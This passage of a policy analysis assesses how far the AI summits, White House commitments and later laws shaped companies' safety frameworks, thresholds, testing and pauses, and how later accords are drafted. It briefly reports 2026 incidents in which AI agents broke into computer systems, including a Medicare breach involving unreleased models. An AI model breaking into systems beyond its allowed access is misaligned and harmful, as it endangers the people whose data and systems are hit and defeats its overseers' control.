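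### Signatories and companies that did not sign

Three of the Seoul signatories already had a framework, and nine of the other seventeen published one within ten months, which is a large change. METR lists no framework from a company that didn't sign.

A weakness of this comparison is that most of the leading developers outside China signed, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with. Two of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) did not sign. The index's reviewers graded a wide range of conduct, using evidence up to June 2026, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points.

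| Group | Companies and scores | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed and published a framework | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, xAI 0.65 | 1.78 |
| Signed but published none | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) 0.88, Mistral 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Did not sign | Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 | 0.67 |

Signing the Seoul commitments made no visible difference on its own. Z.ai and Alibaba are the closest match, since both are Chinese developers without a framework. Only Z.ai signed, but their index scores are almost identical. Mistral also signed, and it came last. The signatories that also published a framework scored much better on average, but they are mostly the largest and richest developers, which can afford more safety staff even without the summits. The index also slightly favours signatories, because support for the commitments is one of its 37 indicators.

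Chinese law also influenced these scores. The reviewers thought the three Chinese companies' marks largely reflected domestic regulation. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers had praised China's binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. On some indicators, the rules gave Chinese firms a stronger minimum standard than their Western competitors had.

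The comparison between signatories and other companies would also underestimate Seoul's effect if the summit influenced companies that never signed. It may have helped to inspire the domestic safety pledge, discussed earlier, that seventeen Chinese developers made in December 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits. Pistillo describes the pledge as a similar initiative and quotes a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", which resemble thresholds.

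### What the White House commitments achieved

The eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 are the strongest alternative to the summits as an explanation for the change. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward people who report flaws, mark AI-generated images and audio, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and work on society's greatest challenges.

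Much of the content of the White House commitments reappeared in Seoul. The list of existing good practices that the Seoul signatories affirmed covers several of the same tasks, and so does their promise to build models that help with the world's greatest challenges. The White House commitments did not require a safety framework, a threshold or a plan to stop, so the summits are more plausibly responsible for those parts of the Seoul text.

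Wang and colleagues tested whether the companies had kept their promises to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the sixteen companies on them, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 363 of them (about 76%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

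The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
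| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The best result, on marking AI-generated images and sound, overstates how much the companies did. Eight of the sixteen did not make models that produce such content, so they met the commitment without doing anything. The other eight still averaged 84%, helped by an industry standard that most of them had a role in running.

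For the worst area, the security of model weights, Wang and colleagues give two different averages, both poor. The averages differ because the paper lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points but gives it full marks in the detailed scores. But the companies had not promised to publish exactly how they guard their weights, and doing so may help a thief. A score of zero therefore means that outsiders found no evidence, not that the company had done nothing.

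Every company reported what its models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since customers want to know what they are buying. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared information with the government in the way the researchers required. Companies seem to keep voluntary promises most reliably when the promised action would benefit them anyway.

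The study also supports the suspicion that willing companies sign first. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap. They suggest that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better.

None of these figures shows how much the companies changed. If they were already doing half of what they promised in July 2023, an average of 53% would mean the commitments achieved almost nothing. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the signing and no group of companies that had refused to sign. Most claims about Seoul have the same problem, but the Paris deadline at least produced new documents on known dates.

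### Laws, staff and accidents

Law is the main rival explanation for the frameworks of early 2025. By January of that year, the second draft of the EU's code of practice included a commitment to adopt a safety and security framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. A company writing a framework for the Paris summit could expect to need a similar one for the EU, which probably made the work seem more worthwhile. But the draft code doesn't explain why Meta and Microsoft finished their frameworks in the week before the summit, since no EU deadline fell then.

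American state laws came too late to have prompted the frameworks, since California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were not in force when the frameworks appeared. The laws may, however, explain why companies keep and expand frameworks that they first wrote voluntarily.

| Rule | What it adds to a voluntary framework |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A developer of the most capable general-purpose models can show that it complies with the act by signing the code, which requires a framework that meets set criteria |
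| California's SB 53 | A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Holds large developers to their published frameworks, much as California does |

Stelling and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation in California. Even so, a possible fine gives companies a stronger reason to keep up their frameworks. A company that wrote one to satisfy a summit could neglect it afterwards with little consequence. Anthropic's separate compliance document and the fuller frameworks that the Future of Life Institute noticed in 2026 both fit this explanation. The European code does not necessarily make a framework public, because a developer could give it only to the AI Office.

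Companies also want a good reputation among the people they hope to hire. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. Amodei's account of using new recruits to spread good practice, described earlier, depends on the same motive. This motive is only partly separate from the summits' influence, because the Paris deadline put companies' reputations at risk by giving outsiders a date on which to compare them.

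The break-ins and other accidents of 2026 cannot explain documents written a year earlier, but they are much more relevant to why companies stopped work.

### From a Seoul promise to a legal duty

A summit could also influence companies indirectly, by spreading a practice that legislators later made compulsory. Bengio, who wanted regulation alongside the Seoul commitments, called them a step towards "an international governance regime", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

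The promise to set thresholds is a good case to trace, because similar wording appears at each stage.

| Date | Text | What it says about thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | British guide for Bletchley | Define them by "specific, testable observations", so that different observers would agree |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitment II | Set the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it |
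| By January 2025 | EU code, second draft | Set levels at which a risk would be unacceptable without suitable safeguards |
| 2025 | EU code, final version | Define measurable levels based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| 2025 | California's SB 53 | Describe the thresholds used to assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk |

The second European draft is very close to the Seoul commitments. Both define a threshold as the point at which a risk would be unacceptable if the company did nothing more to reduce it. California's clause is weaker in one respect, because it covers how a company identifies a dangerous capability, whereas the Seoul signatories also promised to decide how much risk was too much. Both California's clause and the Seoul commitments let the company choose the threshold.

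The drafters do not credit the Seoul commitments in any of these clauses. They come closest in the second European draft, where they ask companies to align their risk levels with "best practice and international approaches". The Seoul commitments would fit that description, but so would several other texts.

The drafters could also have taken the idea from the companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the safety measures in a draft of the code with passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. The comparison was not meant to establish who had copied whom, but it shows how much material the companies had already provided. In a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's policy, one participant argued that the policy was probably a substantial catalyst for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's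 frameworks, for the Seoul commitments, and for SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. If that is right, the Seoul commitments and the later laws are similar partly because Anthropic's policy influenced both.

The Seoul summit probably still influenced the legislators. When only three companies had a framework, the others could have objected that a law requiring one was based on an experiment by a few cautious firms. That objection was much harder to make once twelve companies had one, including a chip maker and a Korean internet company. A law that turns existing promises into duties is also easier for those companies to comply with than an unfamiliar requirement would be, so they have less reason to fight it. This is an inference from the order of events, and a legislator's own account could show that it is wrong.

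### What each practice owes to the summits

The spread of safety frameworks is the change that can best be credited to the summits. The idea did not come from the summits, and the three companies whose frameworks mattered most in 2023 and 2024 would very likely have written one anyway. But the Seoul promise and the Paris deadline best explain why up to nine other companies published theirs when they did. Some of the nine would probably have written a framework later to comply with European law.

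The evidence that the summits led companies to set thresholds is weaker. All three early frameworks had thresholds, but only six of the nine later ones did, although every signatory had promised to set them. Thresholds are the hardest part of a framework, and a company can leave them out and still publish the rest. The summits therefore spread the idea of thresholds, but less effectively than they spread frameworks. They had even less influence on where companies set their thresholds, since the ministers' plan for shared ones had produced nothing by the Paris summit.

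The summits did much more to bring about testing by governments than testing by other outsiders. METR's predecessor had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Bletchley, and the July 2023 commitments to the White House already included tests by outside experts. Sunak announced the British government's institute a week before Bletchley, and the understanding reached there gave companies a public reason to cooperate with it. The government might have founded the institute without a summit, since 62% of British respondents in its survey backed the idea, but getting nine companies to accept a role for governments on the same day would have been harder. The effect was narrow at first, and by the end of 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal testing agreements with the American institute.

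The case for crediting the summits is weakest for decisions to halt. Seoul did lead more companies to write about halting in their frameworks. Of the nine later frameworks, six set conditions for not releasing a model, and five set conditions for halting its development. But Anthropic had made its promise to pause before the Bletchley summit, and by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their promises to pause alone. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for a slowdown that year, but only on the condition that other companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time.

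The pauses of 2026 had causes other than the summits. OpenAI acted after break-ins by its agents and alarming test results, and Anthropic said it had raised its own standards. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security under export-control rules, and it later restricted an OpenAI model in a similar way. The cyber threshold that led OpenAI to restrict Astra is part of a framework that the company first published five months before the Seoul summit.

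## What participants learned about drafting commitments

Anyone drafting a new commitment can learn from how companies treated the earlier ones. The drafter has six main choices:

- how exactly to describe the task;
- whether to set a deadline;
- who will check that a company has done it;
- whether all companies must use the same danger thresholds;
- who has to sign;
- what happens to a signatory that breaks its promise.

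Much of the advice on these choices dates from early 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the fullest account. It draws partly on a workshop with representatives of the earlier summits' organisers. Its 30 authors include Bengio, several researchers based in China and two Google DeepMind employees, and not all of them agree with every recommendation.

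*What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a GovAI blog post by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, reached similar conclusions. Four of the five authors also worked on the Oxford report, so the two publications are not fully independent. Both groups wrote before the Paris summit and couldn't know how many companies would meet its deadline. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, just after the summit.

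### How exactly to describe the task

Dennis and colleagues advised governments to focus on a few achievable commitments. They thought securing the existing promises might matter more than strengthening them, because governments that demanded too much too quickly could lose participants, especially while a new US administration was taking office. This is good advice for getting companies to sign, but it does less to ensure that they act on what they signed.

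The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how hard it is to hold a company to the loosely worded Seoul commitments. A drafter could close some of the gaps with a few words. The tighter wording below is only an illustration.

| Gap in a promise of outside testing | How the gap has mattered | Tighter wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which version outsiders test | The UK institute probably tested a weaker Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave to selected users | "the version it will release" |
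| How long they have | A developer can give access a few days before launch and still say that outsiders tested the model | "for at least four weeks" |
| When the public sees the results | Google published its full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro more than a month after launch | "on the day of release" |
| Who the testers are | Google left their names out of that report | "naming the testers and the access they had" |

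A company could do all of this and still release a model that alarmed its testers. It is much easier to be exact about a procedure than about how safe a model must be. A fixed period can also become outdated, since four weeks may be enough for one model but too short for the next.

Anthropic's original promise to pause was about as plain as such a promise can be, and the company later had to drop it publicly. Other companies that saw this have a reason to keep their next promise vague.

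### Whether to set a deadline

Velasco and colleagues considered regular meetings essential for turning discussion into firm commitments. Their main example was the companies' promise in Seoul to present frameworks in Paris. Between the two summits, in November 2024, six months after Seoul, the UK's safety institute and GovAI held a conference where companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks. The cluster of new frameworks in early 2025 supports this view, although not every company met the deadline.

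A deadline of "the next summit" has become weaker because the summits have moved further apart. Seoul followed Bletchley by less than seven months, and Paris followed Seoul by less than nine. India held its summit a year later, and Geneva will follow 16 months after that. A company that made a promise in New Delhi therefore has nearly twice as long to keep it as one that did so in Seoul. Drafters can avoid this problem by setting a calendar date.

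Dennis and colleagues thought that six to nine months between summits might suit the pace of AI, but they doubted that heads of government could meet so often. As a compromise, Velasco and colleagues proposed an annual summit for leaders, with smaller meetings of ministers and technical experts in between to review progress on earlier promises. A company that had done nothing would then have to explain itself before the deadline as well as after it.

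### Who checks

Dennis and colleagues wanted the summits to become the main international forum for tracking the Seoul commitments, with companies reporting to the other participants. But according to the RUSI commentary, the programme for France's summit left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks, and the organisers sidelined the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report. METR, SaferAI and The Midas Project did most of the tracking on their own initiative.

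Velasco and colleagues recommended a small permanent staff to carry knowledge from one summit to the next, alongside a team appointed by each host. The previous, current and next hosts would also plan together as a "troika". Hosts would then be less likely to forget earlier promises, but they could still ignore them, because each would keep the final say over what its summit produced. A host that wants companies to invest has a motive to leave out awkward follow-up on those promises again.

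A progress report at a summit would still be a company's account of its own work. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see much more than a summit audience would, although both companies keep some control over what the evaluators publish. A drafter who wants an independent check has to specify who chooses the checker, what the checker may see and whether the company can stop publication.

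### Whether to share thresholds

Since the Seoul ministers' plan for shared thresholds stalled, governments and companies have come closer to agreeing on how to measure danger than on how much to accept.

Suppose two companies give their models the same 100 dangerous laboratory tasks. Company A has promised to stop if its model solves 50 of them, and Company B if its model solves 80. If both models solve 65, A has to stop but B doesn't. Because the companies use the same test, outsiders can see that A's limit is stricter. Only a shared limit would prevent A from falling behind B because it was more careful.

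A shared limit could also make A's promise weaker than it was before, if B will accept nothing stricter than 80 and both companies adopt that number. Drafters can avoid this by agreeing on a maximum and encouraging companies to set lower limits for themselves, although competition would still push A towards the maximum.

### Who has to sign

Dennis and colleagues argued that without the United States and China, the summits risked becoming "a largely empty exercise". Most of the leading companies are American. China regards itself as a founding member of the summit series, but it does not accept the Western-led G7 and OECD as legitimate places to decide global rules. The United Nations includes both countries, but Dennis and colleagues considered it poorly suited to working out detailed technical agreements between major powers.

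They suggested putting security prominently on the agenda to keep the United States involved, and encouraging Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance to join the Seoul commitments. None of the three has joined. The only summit declarations that both the United States and China have signed are those from Bletchley and New Delhi, which required very little of companies. This is a small sample, but it suggests that drafters who insist on having both countries sign may have to accept a weak text.

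A company can publish figures on how people use its model without losing anything important to a competitor that doesn't, so a promise to do so doesn't need as many signatories. Withholding a model is riskier when competitors carry on, and even their signatures may not reassure a company. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in Seoul alongside most of their main rivals, but both later added provisions about competitors' conduct to their safety frameworks. A promise that could put a company at a disadvantage therefore needs a credible way to check compliance as well as many signatories.

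### What follows a breach

The Seoul text includes no penalties, and critics of later agreements have focused on this weakness. Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had no objection to the content of the Paris Call, but thought it would fail without penalties and regulators to follow up, "because it hasn't worked before". His claim is too broad for safety frameworks, which many companies published without any threat of a fine, but it fits the promises that would require more of a company.

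Summit organisers could refuse to invite a company that broke its word, a penalty that requires no new law. Velasco and colleagues recommended setting criteria for joining the summits' core group and reviewing them periodically. Their examples include technical capability and expert talent, but not whether a participant has kept its earlier promises. Adding that criterion would give the organisers some leverage, though they would probably hesitate to use it against a leading developer, since a summit on frontier models needs the companies that build them.

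Many governments now want more than promises from AI companies. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The British government hopes to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to assemble a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI, according to *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026).

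### Frontier risk, a wider agenda or two tracks

The subject of a summit affects all six choices, because people can't write an exact promise about everything or expect the same companies to care about every topic. Velasco and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a treaty that succeeded partly because of its clear scope. They compared three possibilities for the AI summits:

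- Only the safety of the most capable models, as at Bletchley. This allows concentrated progress, but people who mainly hope to benefit from AI may find it too negative.
- The same models, but with their benefits included, as in Seoul. Governments could discuss scientific discovery and fair access alongside danger, which would attract more participants.
- AI in general, as in Paris, including topics such as the future of work and misinformation. This brings in many more companies and could entangle the summit in older disputes, such as how to regulate social media.

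Dennis and colleagues thought the wider agenda at the Paris summit could draw in emerging AI powers such as India but might also dilute the work on safety. India later argued more strongly for a wider agenda at its own summit.

Velasco and colleagues proposed that each summit have two tracks. In Track 1, the countries most involved in advanced AI would discuss its safety and governance with the leading companies. In Track 2, a larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public. Governments would concentrate any political declarations on Track 1, while the host would set the agenda for Track 2.

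The proposal would keep safety from being crowded out, but it would distribute power awkwardly. Track 1 members would choose future hosts from among themselves, and their steering committee could propose which countries to invite to Track 2. A country could suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease without having any say in Track 1. Dennis and colleagues recognised a similar problem with hosting and suggested that a leading AI country co-host each summit with another country. Companies might also gain influence over the rules that restrain them. Google DeepMind employees were among the Oxford authors and so helped to recommend a seat for companies like theirs, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

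Campos and Touzet supported two tracks and suggested a new forum if the two tracks failed. Their model was the 1955 Geneva conference on peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Sharing technical knowledge about civilian uses led Cold War rivals to discuss nuclear safety too, which helped produce a lasting international forum. The comparison is limited because governments controlled most nuclear technology in 1955, while companies build most frontier models today.

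Discussions have since split roughly into two tracks, though nobody organised the split. The New Delhi summit concentrated on access and adoption, while companies negotiated their next promises on frontier risk at the White House, the French presidential palace and a Scottish country house. These meetings had different participants and no common staff, so nobody was responsible for making the resulting promises consistent.

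### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan on independent audits and internal controls on 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and reads the plan as a US decision to stay with self-regulation.

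The companies signed the accord without specific dates. They agreed on some dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, 65 days after signing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed.

| Date | What each company should do | How firmly it agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety | Agreed to do it |
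| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including ones to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways | Agreed to do it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed to it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying | "Will aim to" |

These deadlines are good because they are close, they are calendar dates, and an outsider can find out fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor. The concern about models entering other systems also matches what went wrong in the summer. However, the company hires its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, which aren't due until a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. The wording is weakest for the board committee, which decides whether the company has kept the other promises.

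Press reports disagree about how binding the accord is. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls it "nonbinding". LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the same report but describes the deadlines as binding. It adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them, which matters more than whether they are called binding.

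### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part, many of them by video, including Altman, Amodei and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six governments and ten companies signed at first:

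- Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

The list of signatories remains open. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omitted Sakana AI. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

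The signatories say their text, which contains three main commitments, builds partly on the Seoul commitments. Five of the ten companies had signed both, including Mistral, which had no safety framework at the last count.

The signatories will first build a common framework and technical standards for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, readers could compare companies without working out how each one ran its tests.

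In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This is stronger than anything in the Seoul text, but it depends on a country having such standards. Governments also recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

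Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way to shut down any model they control, even during training or internal use. Covering training and internal use addresses a real problem, because the Medicare breach and other incidents of 2026 involved models that were not yet on sale. But developers did not agree on when they must shut a model down, so a company can keep the promise without ever doing so. In Seoul, companies had at least promised to stop once they could not keep a risk below their own threshold.

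The promise on outside testing is especially weak. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could reasonably claim to comply by continuing what it already does. The developers also say they are "working on" a clear governance structure, whereas the Seoul signatories had already promised to assign responsibilities and resources.

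The third commitment covers warnings. Signatories want rapid alerts about serious incidents, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. But they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing information "would help". The text also sets no time limit for warnings, though one would have been useful after OpenAI's slow report of the Medicare breach.

#### Whether it lacks teeth

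The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a civil society group, said the Paris Call lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article also notes that the Paris Call sets no shared risk limits. CeSIA knows the summits well, since Charles Martinet, who helped lead the writing of the Oxford report, has worked there.

The wording largely supports CeSIA's view. The text has no dates or penalties, and it gives no new body the power to investigate a company. Its signatories also cite the September call for control of frontier models as groundwork, but they did not adopt that call's demand for mandatory testing. The published versions also differ. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits the word. The omission may be a slip,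 but it concerns the part of the agreement that critics consider weakest.

Other critics of company practice supported the Paris Call. Its civil society endorsers include SaferAI, which had given the companies' frameworks low marks, and Bengio's organisation LawZero. Their support makes sense if they see the Call as a basis for later laws. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* casts doubt on how well the Call can work without the two countries that lead in AI.

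### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI company leaders and others to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises policy discussions, then ran confidential talks and drafted ten principles, which it published on 4 December. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the drafters wanted to describe human values and limits against which people could judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation.

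The principles are correspondingly broad, calling for prudence with frontier AI, human accountability, and fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. One states that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A court might give those words an exact meaning, but they would be little help to a company deciding whether to release a model. A company could even benefit from not looking for harms, if that made them count as unforeseeable. SaferAI found that most companies barely plan to search for unfamiliar risks.

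It is also unclear which companies, if any, have committed to the principles. LaCasse describes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as signatories, while the foundation merely lists companies whose staff took part. George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed the principles and said companies had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, thought engineers would have to put the principles into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life. A drafter could start from his suggestion, because a company can name a responsible person and an outsider can check that it has.

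### How the later texts compare

| Choice | Seoul commitments | New Delhi commitments | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactness | Detailed on what to publish, looser on testing | Fairly clear on usage data, loose on languages | Clear tasks, but companies write the standards | Clear on having a shutdown mechanism, loose on when to use it and on testing | Broad principles |
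| Deadline | Paris summit, for frameworks | Next summit, for usage data only | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | None |
| Checking | Outsiders, using what companies publish | No checker reported | Auditor hired by the company, and a board committee | National authorities, and evaluators "where appropriate" | No checker named |
| Shared thresholds | No, each company sets its own | No | None reported | Common evaluation framework, but no common limits | None reported |
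| Signatories | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | 13 companies | Six American companies | Ten companies and six governments at first | No official list |
| Breach | No penalty | No penalty reported | No known penalty | No penalty, but governments favour clearer legal responsibility | No penalty reported |

The White House accord has the best deadlines of the three later texts and is probably the most likely to produce visible action soon. The Paris Call covers more of the problem and is the only one with a plan for making companies' results comparable. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Google and Meta have therefore promised to hire auditors but not to publish evaluations in the common format, while Microsoft and Mistral have promised the reverse. A company that wants to show good faith could voluntarily follow both.

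No later text improves on the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks remain intolerable. The drafters got better at specifying steps that a company can take while continuing to build and sell its models, such as hiring an auditor. These steps may reveal a danger earlier, but the company still decides whether the danger outweighs the benefits.

### What the Geneva hosts have planned

Switzerland has announced two priorities for the Geneva summit in June 2027: using AI to bring prosperity and progress to everyone, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, who used to run the physics laboratory CERN, will put the plans into effect. The priorities resemble the Oxford report's two tracks, but the government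 has not announced a separate track for frontier models.

The plans deal most directly with who takes part. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, wants to include developing countries, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l’IA à Genève*. Holding the event next to the UN's AI for Good summit may also make it easier for them to attend. But Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the Swiss government dropped a separate meeting of heads of state and government to save money. Velasco and colleagues believed that the presence of these leaders had encouraged companies to give safety more priority, so dropping their meeting could make companies less eager to arrive with something to show.

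The budget for the 2027 summit is only about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government wants private companies to contribute. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* says sponsors will not be allowed undue influence. The organisers could make this assurance easier to believe by publishing who paid and how much, especially if they want to check whether AI companies have kept their promises.

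So far, the Geneva summit has provided a deadline mainly through its date, because the New Delhi signatories promised their usage data by then. The hosts also hope to agree on roadmaps that will outlast the event, and these could contain new deadlines. In NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), Rösti says he wants stable processes for international dialogue. These could include regular checks on companies, but he has not said they will.

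Continuity between summits has improved somewhat. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, and the Swiss president said in February 2026 that he looked forward to working with it, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). This gives the Emirates roughly the two years' notice that the Oxford report recommended. India, Switzerland and the Emirates could form the troika that the report proposed and keep a common record of what companies have promised.

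Outsiders are still trying to influence the agenda. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) draws on a roundtable and 55 written submissions. The Swiss announcements do not yet cover the other three choices: how exact any new company promises should be, whether companies should share thresholds, and what should happen to a company that breaks its promises.
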